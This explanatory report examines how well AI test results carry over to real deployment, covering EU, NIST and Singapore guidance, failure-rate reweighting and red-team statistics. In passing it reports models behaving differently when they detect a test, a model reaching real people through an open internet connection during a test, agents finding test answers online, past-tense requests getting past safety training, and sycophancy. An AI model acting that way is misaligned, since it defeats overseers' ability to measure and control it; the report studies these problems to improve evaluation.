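Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it specifies little about how to test them. The European Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these subjects, including Article 15.

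Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Article 10 requires the test data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires.

The Act also allows "testing in real-world conditions" but doesn't require it, so providers can test on stored data instead. Article 60 lets providers of certain high-risk systems try them on real people before launch. They generally need informed consent and a plan that the authorities have approved, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The trial can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more.

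### Which conditions have to match

The voluntary texts give more detail about individual test conditions than the binding ones, which hardly mention them. NIST's *Measure*, a guide to putting the framework into practice, suggests testing in "non-optimized conditions", comparing results from before and after deployment, and documenting every difference between the test setting and the field. NIST accepts that testing a system across its full range of use is often difficult and sometimes impossible. It also recommends some tests that deliberately differ from the field, because they help to find a system's limits.

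Singapore AISI gives the most specific guidance. It advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. It also advises them to include vague questions, malicious requests and different kinds of user, and to check any artificially generated test messages against real user logs. The advice on memory matters because Jain and colleagues found that memory can make a model more sycophantic.

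Singapore AISI recommends isolating tests from live systems, so evaluators have to imitate tools instead of connecting the real ones. Isolation can prevent incidents like the one in the UK institute's July 2026 test, when a model reached real people through an open internet connection. But it also makes the test less like the field, and a model may detect that its tools are imitations. The International Network recognises such detection as a threat to external validity and asks evaluators to report any signs in a model's output that it identified the situation as a possible test.

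### A benefits office's chatbot

Suppose a public benefits office wants to buy a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, remembers earlier conversations, looks up records and can submit or close a claim.

An office that followed NIST's framework would describe its applicants and how they will use the chatbot. It would test the chatbot in similar conditions and record the remaining differences, such as staff playing the applicants. The framework sets no pass mark, and the office could adopt only part of it or none.

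If the office belongs to a US federal agency and the chatbot's output is a principal basis for closing claims, the system is high-impact and the agency must test it. If the agency can't access the vendor's model, it may send questions to the service and observe the answers. The agency must also complete an impact assessment and have a colleague who did not work on the system review it. The memorandum doesn't require real applicants to write the questions, and it has no specific rule about testing with memory switched on. If the chatbot only explained the rules for benefits, it would probably not be high-impact, and the memorandum would not require the agency to test it.

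In the EU, a chatbot that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits would generally be high-risk. From December 2027, its provider would have to test it against thresholds set in advance and declare its accuracy. The provider would first have to decide what accuracy means for a system that both holds conversations and changes records. The provider could meet these duties without testing the chatbot on any real applicants. The developer of the underlying language model may have separate commitments. The International Network notes that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

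Following Singapore AISI, the office would test the finished chatbot through the applicants' own interface, using a copy of the records system so that no test could close a real claim. It would score the chatbot's steps as well as the result, and check whether the chatbot had submitted a claim when it said it had. The office could decide that some failures, such as showing one applicant's file to another, must be fixed before launch even if they occur only once in testing. For other failures, it could compare the chatbot with the office's staff or with an earlier version.

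The International Network's document covers existing automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It excludes tests of agents that use tools, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. The office could use it to measure how well the model answers questions about benefits, but would need other guidance for testing how the chatbot uses its power to close claims.

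### Whether open-ended conversation has a deployment distribution

Wording such as "similar to the deployment setting" assumes that someone can describe that setting. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that nobody has a ready-made description for open-ended conversation. A statistician can always assign a probability to every possible message, but those probabilities may be wrong. What people type next depends on their own choices, the interface, the task and the model's previous answer. Past conversations alone can't reveal the process that will produce future ones.

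For example, suppose the benefits chatbot fails on 1 percent of simple questions and 20 percent of disputes about eligibility. If disputes make up 10 percent of the test, the overall failure rate is 2.9 percent. If applicants then discover that the chatbot will argue their case, and disputes rise to 30 percent of conversations, the rate becomes 6.7 percent. The rate rises because the chatbot has changed what people ask, even though it is no worse at either kind of question. A face-matching algorithm at a border has much less influence on which travellers arrive than the chatbot has on which questions people ask.

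Mukundan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark average can't guarantee performance in a particular use unless someone justifies the assumptions that connect the two. They want regulators to require a statement of which tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions a test result covers, with evidence linking the tests to those limits. For a tightly bounded workflow, an evaluator may be able to defend an assumed distribution of cases. For other uses, they say, evaluators should test plausible scenarios and make narrower claims. If the evidence is too weak for the intended use, the institution should gather more, narrow the use or not rely on the system. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their scheme works in practice.

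OpenAI's replays partly address this argument. When a chatbot already has users, a sample of their conversations can be used to estimate what they will ask its successor. For GPT-5.4, changes in conversations alone would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is accurate enough for some decisions, and OpenAI could measure this error only by comparing the forecasts with real use, which is the kind of evidence Mukundan and colleagues ask for. The benefits office has no such conversations if this is its first chatbot. It could start with questions that applicants have asked staff, but people may well ask a chatbot different things.

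### The case for flexible wording

If nobody can fully describe the field, nobody could obey a law that required tests to match it exactly. The Australian government's standard for its agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, says that full test coverage of an AI system "may be challenging and not viable", and recommends sampling combinations of conditions instead. Requiring an exact match could also cause harm, because tests would have to include live tools even where a model might use them to attack outsiders. A fixed list of conditions would become outdated. One written for face recognition in 2019 would have included lighting and camera angle, but not memory or whether the system recognises a test.

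Flexible wording also lets regulators match the amount of testing to the harm a failure could cause. A chatbot that gives a library's opening hours doesn't need the same test as one that closes benefit claims.

The main drawback is that the organisation that wants to deploy a system usually also decides whether its test was similar enough. A vendor could call mugshots similar to pictures from a shop's security cameras because both show faces, and a regulator would have little basis to object if the rule said only "similar". Companies also could not easily turn broad duties into tests without detailed standards, as the EU's postponement suggests.

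NIST's suggestion to document differences reduces the first problem without demanding an exact match. A vendor that had to write "tested on mugshots, for use with ceiling cameras" would give the buyer a reason to ask for another test. The closest binding equivalent is probably Article 13 of the EU Act, which will require a provider to tell buyers about known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect a system's accuracy. But a provider can disclose only what it knows or can foresee, and several of the differences that mattered most in the field, such as the nurses' slow internet connections in Thailand, came to light only after people had started using the system. NIST (2026) therefore considers monitoring after deployment necessary to confirm that a system works as expected, although it says the methods for doing this are still at an early stage.

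## How to judge whether a test reproduces deployment closely enough

Any vendor that records every difference between its test and the field will have a long list, and somebody must then decide which differences matter. Researchers who run experiments on people have faced this problem for decades, usually because they want to know whether a drug or a school programme that worked in one place will work in another. They ask about the effect of a treatment, whereas the buyer of an AI system often just wants to know its failure rate, but most of the researchers' reasoning applies to both questions.

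### Why a result may not carry over

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, ask whether a causal relationship still holds when the people, treatments, outcomes or settings change. The new setting doesn't have to be broader than the old one. In their example, a reader knows how an early education programme affected reading scores of poor Black children in Memphis in the 1980s, and wonders whether a partly similar programme would now raise maths scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. For an AI system, the "treatment" is the whole product as people use it, including its camera, tools or memory.

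The safest way to make a test represent the field is to draw its cases from the field at random. Shadish and colleagues recommend this whenever it is feasible, but say it rarely is, because many sites refuse to take part and nobody has a complete list of possible treatments. Otherwise, evaluators can choose cases deliberately, either typical ones or ones that differ in ways that might matter. No statistical theory guarantees that results from cases chosen this way hold elsewhere, and typical cases reveal little about unusual ones.

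In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Cartwright (2012) separates the claim that something works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. Her main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that combined feeding, health measures and lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh then copied the project. After six years, Save the Children UK found malnutrition as common in the project areas as elsewhere, although caregivers in the project areas knew more about looking after children. In Bean's experiment with medical chatbots, many participants likewise saw a relevant diagnosis but left it out of their answer.

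Cartwright argues that a policy works only with the right "support factors". Barring coincidence, its average effect is the same in two places only if every combination of these factors is equally common in both. A fast internet connection was a support factor for eye screening in Thailand. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, also criticises the usual advice to apply results only in settings like the study's. Researchers run trials because they don't know all the factors that matter, so they can't easily judge whether another setting is similar in the right ways. Rules that require "similar" test conditions have the same weakness.

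### Calculating the field failure rate

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature mostly lists reasons why a result might not carry over and rarely states the assumptions under which it would. In their simplest example, researchers want to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

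The same calculation works for failures:

field failure rate = sum over all z of (failure rate given z) × (field share of z)

Here z is a kind of case, such as a poor image. Using each kind's share of the test cases, instead of its share of the field cases, gives the overall test result. The table shows an invented example for a face recognition system, where the failure rate is the miss rate.

| Image quality | Miss rate | Share of test | Share of field | Contribution to test result | Contribution to field rate |
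|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 90% | 20% | 0.90 points | 0.20 points |
| Medium | 5% | 9% | 40% | 0.45 points | 2.00 points |
| Poor | 40% | 1% | 40% | 0.40 points | 16.00 points |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 1.75% | 18.20% |

The system misses ten times as many people in the field as in the test, although its miss rate for each kind of image is the same in both. A buyer could have calculated this in advance from the three miss rates and each kind's share of field images, but not from the overall test result alone.

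The calculation makes two assumptions. First, the failure rate for each kind of case must be the same in the test and the field, so a poor image from the shop must be as hard to match as a poor image from the test. Second, every kind of case found in the field must also occur in the test, a condition called overlap. *From Local to Global* (2019), a study of how well findings about fertility carry over between places, states both as formal conditions for extrapolating to a new setting.

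If the test lacked some kinds of image found in the field, the formula gives only a range for the field miss rate. Suppose 10 percent of field images are of an untested kind, such as faces filmed from directly above, and the other 90 percent keep the 20/40/40 mix. The tested kinds contribute 0.9 × 18.2, or about 16.4 percentage points, to the miss rate. The untested kind adds nothing if the system never fails on it, and 10 points if it always does. The field miss rate is therefore between 16.4 and 26.4 percent, and testing more images of the kinds already covered would not narrow that range.

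A range may be enough for a decision. Mukundan and colleagues propose asking whether the planned action is justified across the whole range. A buyer who can accept a miss rate of 30 percent can go ahead, and one who can accept only 10 percent should look for another system. If the limit is 20 percent, the system is good enough only if it misses no more than about 36 percent of the untested images, so that buyer needs one further test, of faces filmed from above.

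### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

The calculation can mislead if the categories only stand in for what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers have recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. The skills don't affect the treatment or its outcome, but they vary with age, which does. If New Yorkers have different skills only because they acquire them younger, the Los Angeles result applies to them without adjustment. If the skills differ because New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both situations, so the researchers have to know why the two cities differ.

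An evaluator who uses file size to judge image quality could misjudge a shop's images. Small files are often blurred, but the shop's files may be small because its cameras compress sharp pictures more. Treating those images as poor would then make the forecast less accurate than the raw test result.

A system can also change the mix of cases it receives. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a drug that works partly by altering a biological marker of the disease. The correct weights are then the shares of people at each marker level while taking the drug. For the benefits office's chatbot, they are the shares of simple questions and disputes once applicants are used to the chatbot, which a pilot might reveal.

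Reweighting also can't fix a test that measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI could have reweighted the approval ratings for its April 2025 update to represent any mix of users, but it still would not have learned how often the model flattered them.

### Which conditions are material

A shorter version of the formula shows when a difference between test and field is harmless. Take a condition that is either present or absent, and suppose it raises the failure rate by d. The overall rate is then the rate without the condition plus d times the condition's share of cases. Subtracting the test's rate from the field's gives:

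field failure rate − test failure rate = d × (field share − test share)

In the benefits office example, d was 19 percentage points for disputes and their share rose by 20 points, so the overall failure rate rose by 19 × 0.2, or 3.8 points, to 6.7 percent. This difference doesn't affect the office's decision if it can accept a 10 percent failure rate, but if it can accept only 5 percent, the test led it to approve a chatbot it should have rejected.

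A condition is material if it changes the result, differs between the test and the field, and could reverse the decision. An evaluator has to reproduce each material condition or measure its effect and adjust for it, but can leave out any other condition. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) supports the first criterion, since it traces most concerns about external validity to treatment effects that vary. If a treatment worked equally well on everyone, it would not matter who took part in the trial.

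Whether a condition matters depends on the system as well as the setting. In the kiosk study, only the older face detectors had trouble with kiosk pictures, so a buyer of the neural network could have tested it on enrolment pictures alone.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes adjust test results for deployment conditions, as when the UK's National Physical Laboratory scaled false alert rates to watchlists of different lengths. Other conditions have to be part of the test itself. For example, a test of Rite Aid's face recognition system has to include poor pictures like those its employees enrolled, and a test of a sepsis model has to use only scores from before treatment.

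An evaluator can often rule out a condition as a major source of mismatch between test and field results by knowing either its effect on the failure rate or how much its share of cases differs between the two settings. If the condition changes the failure rate by at most one percentage point, it can't move the overall result by more than one point, even if its share goes from none of the cases to all of them. If its share differs by at most two points, it can't move the result by more than two, however strong its effect. This is useful because developers can measure effects before release more easily than they can measure field shares.

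Checking one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. A face matcher might lose little accuracy when a head is turned or the light is dim, but fail when both happen at once. To catch such failures, the categories in the formula should be combinations of conditions, but eight conditions with three levels each produce 6,561 combinations.

Stating the claim precisely reduces the number of conditions a test must vary. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) treats each combination of conditions as a separate experiment and separates the conditions that stay fixed from those over which the result should generalise. A vendor who promises accuracy with one camera can test with that camera alone and vary only the lighting, distance and people.

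### Learning about the field before release

The materiality test requires some knowledge of the field, which the evaluator lacks. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle". In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott explains that researchers study a substitute because they can't fully study the target. But they seem to need the knowledge they lack about the target to tell whether the substitute is suitable.

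Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare the stages of a process where differences are likely to matter. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, caused cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species break the substance down. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage, while rats and humans do not, so the rat was the better guide. The researchers did not need to observe the entire process in humans.

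AI systems work in stages, and evaluators can often check one stage in the field with little effort. Before introducing Google's eye-screening software, a Thai clinic could have photographed 100 patients and counted how many pictures the software rejected, without needing a specialist or any diagnoses. If the true rejection rate was 20 percent, the count would usually have fallen between 12 and 28, which is accurate enough to show that rejected photographs would be a serious problem.

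This method is better at finding a difference than at measuring its effect on the final outcome. Trott also questions whether it works as well in the social sciences, where mechanisms are harder to define and may be less stable. The same doubt applies to the last stage of many AI deployments, when a person decides whether to follow the system's advice.

### How much a result without failures proves

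Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from a safety test:

- Statistical sufficiency: the test has enough cases to detect differences that matter for safety.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent those in deployment.
- Structural generalisation: good behaviour extends beyond the particular prompts in the test.

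The second requirement covers the shares and overlap in the formula. The third is close to the assumption of equal failure rates. It can fail, as it did when requests phrased in the past tense got past some models' safety training.

The easiest criterion to calculate is whether the test has enough trials. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so a test with no failures gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If a system has no failures on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57 percent. If that bound also held in the field, a chatbot that received a million such requests a day could still give up to 5,700 harmful answers daily.

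A test without failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the rates being compared are small. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure 59 percent of the time. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds.

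These calculations assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families that share a template. If each family has 25 prompts and the correlation within families is 0.1, the test provides about as much information as one with 3.4 times fewer independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 2 percent.

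Evaluators also have to count failures the way users encounter them. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, and that nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

A skilled attempt to break a model's safeguards can be far more informative than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose expert testers would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed attempt then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they would succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models instead of 10 percent, a failed attempt lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers therefore need to try their methods on a model known to have the harmful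 ability and on one they consider acceptable. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build models with a known harmful ability but almost never publish how often their methods succeed against them.

If the test in the earlier example had 2,000 images, of which only 20 were poor, and the system missed eight of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate on poor images would run from 19 to 64 percent. Even if the other two rates were exactly right, the forecast for the field could be anywhere from about 10 to 28 percent. With 800 poor images and the same miss rate, the range would be about 17 to 20 percent. A test can therefore have a different mix from the field and still support a good forecast, provided it has enough of each kind of case that matters.

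However large the sample, a test can predict field behaviour only with an assumption that connects the two. Kaur proves this with a simple case in which all of a model's failures occur on inputs that are nearly absent from the test but common in use. The model can then pass the test without a single failure and still fail most of the time in the field. Kaur also compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

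### Why evaluation awareness breaks both assumptions

Suppose a model behaves well on requests it classifies as tests and worse on those it classifies as real. If the evaluator's categories ignore this classification, the model's failure rate on the same category of request will differ between the test and the field, which violates the first assumption. If the evaluator instead puts requests the model classifies as real in a separate category, nearly all field cases but almost no test cases will fall into it, which violates overlap.

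OpenAI's detector classified at most 1.1 percent of GPT-5.2's ordinary test transcripts as real use, so a test with 10,000 cases would contain at most 110 that looked real. If the model behaved differently when a case looked real, those 110 cases would provide nearly all the evidence about its behaviour in deployment. If the test found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.7 percent, roughly 90 times the 0.03 percent that the full 10,000 cases seem to support. The 110 cases might also be unusual conversations, which would make even the higher bound unreliable.

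More tests of the same kind add little. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, the results of many different tests all reflect that strategy, which limits how much testers can learn from them combined. Trying the testers' methods on another model doesn't solve the problem either, since the methods may work on that model and fail on one that has noticed the test.

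Replaying real conversations brings a test much closer to deployment, because GPT-5.2 rarely identified the replays as tests. This works only for situations that a replay can imitate convincingly.

### Logs and randomised trials

Evaluators can learn more from a test by examining how the agent reached each result. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend systematically studying the agent's instructions, steps and final output. Some cybersecurity agents had found the answers to their test in online blogs, so their scores didn't measure whether they could break into a new system. In other tests, faulty use of tools caused half or more of the failures, so an agent with better tools might do much better in the field.

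Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve airline customers, had lowered the leading agents' measured reliability by nearly 50 percent. Reliability here means how often an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts. Logs also reveal dangerous failures that a pass rate hides, because a pass rate counts an agent that deletes a whole branch of a project's code the same as one that makes a small syntax error.

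Kirgis and colleagues say that log analysis costs far less than running more evaluations. It can show that an agent succeeded because of something the field lacks, or failed because of an obstacle the field doesn't have. But test logs contain no information about field cases that the test left out. The evaluator also has to be clear about what the test is meant to establish, because a strict limit on computing power distorts a measurement of what an agent can do in general but belongs in a test of a product that will have the same limit.

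When people use an AI system to make decisions, a randomised trial can measure how the system affects their performance, which its output alone does not show. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes trials that randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with everyone else's. Random assignment lets evaluators attribute a difference to the AI, unless people in the control group secretly use it or the company updates the model during the trial.

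A good trial shows only that the system worked where it was tested. The guidelines warn about unrepresentative volunteers, short artificial tasks and models that change quickly. They recommend that researchers state the population, task, organisation and AI system the result should apply to, and what further evidence would justify a broader claim. A hospital could use a trial with its own nurses to decide whether to buy a system, but a vendor would need trials in several different hospitals to claim that the system works in most hospitals.

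### The costs and limits of realism

Reproducing every feature of a railway station or a clinic would be extremely expensive, and the materiality test makes most of it unnecessary. Evaluators can drop conditions with small effects, adjust for others by calculation, and spend the money on the few that could change the decision. A small field count, such as the 100 photographs in the Thai example, also costs little compared with withdrawing a system after release.

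Reproducing deployment is harder when the test itself could cause harm. A company can't responsibly give an untested agent access to a hospital's live records, but it can build a copy of the records system and test the agent there. It can then treat the remaining differences between the copy and the real system as an untested kind of case, which widens the forecast range. If deployment isn't justified throughout the wider range, the company can narrow the use, for example by letting the agent read records but not change them.

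Sometimes a test doesn't need to be realistic. Cartwright observes that magnets attract metal objects almost everywhere, and that the Heimlich manoeuvre for choking depends on anatomy that nearly all people share. We can rely on such causes in settings very unlike those of any study, though even a magnet fails if the object isn't metal. But she says that a handful of trials can't establish such reliability without an understanding of why the cause works. For many AI systems, nobody has that understanding yet, so evidence from varied conditions has to take its place.

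An unrealistic test may also be enough for choosing between two products, but it can rank them in the wrong order for the field. Suppose a second face recognition system misses 2 percent of people in good images, 5 percent in medium ones and 20 percent in poor ones. Its overall miss rate is higher than the first system's on the test mix from the earlier example (2.45 percent compared with 1.75) but much lower on the field mix (10.4 percent compared with 18.2). The ranking is certain to hold for every mix only if one system is at least as good as the other on every kind of case.

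### A procedure

An evaluator can combine these ideas in five steps.

1. **List the conditions.** Write down the decision and the highest acceptable failure rate before testing. Then list how the field will differ in its inputs, equipment, people and other conditions, with help from people who work there. State which conditions the claim holds fixed, such as one model of camera.
2. **Vary them.** Change the conditions in the test and record the failure rate for each kind of case. Include enough of the rare and difficult kinds to measure their rates, even if this makes the test less like the field overall. Test combinations where there is a reason to expect trouble, and read the logs to find causes that nobody listed.
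3. **Run a pilot.** Use the system on a small scale under supervision, or run it silently, as some hospitals did with their sepsis model. A silent run is safer, but it can't show how people respond to the output. Count how often each kind of case occurs and look for kinds that the test missed. The 3/n rule applies here too. If a random sample of 300 field cases contains no new kind, such cases probably make up less than 1 percent of the field and can add at most about one percentage point to the failure rate.
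4. **Make a forecast.** Combine the failure rates from the test with the shares from the pilot, and add the uncertainty from small samples and untested kinds. Record the resulting range before release. If part of it lies above the acceptable limit, gather more evidence or narrow the use.
5. **Check after release.** Score a random sample of field cases with the same method as in the test, and include cases in which the system raised no alert, because missed cases are among them. If the forecast was wrong, compare the failure rate for each kind of case with the test's. If the rates match and only the mix has changed, new weights will correct the forecast. If the rates themselves differ, as they did for calculator hacking in OpenAI's replay, the list left out a material condition.
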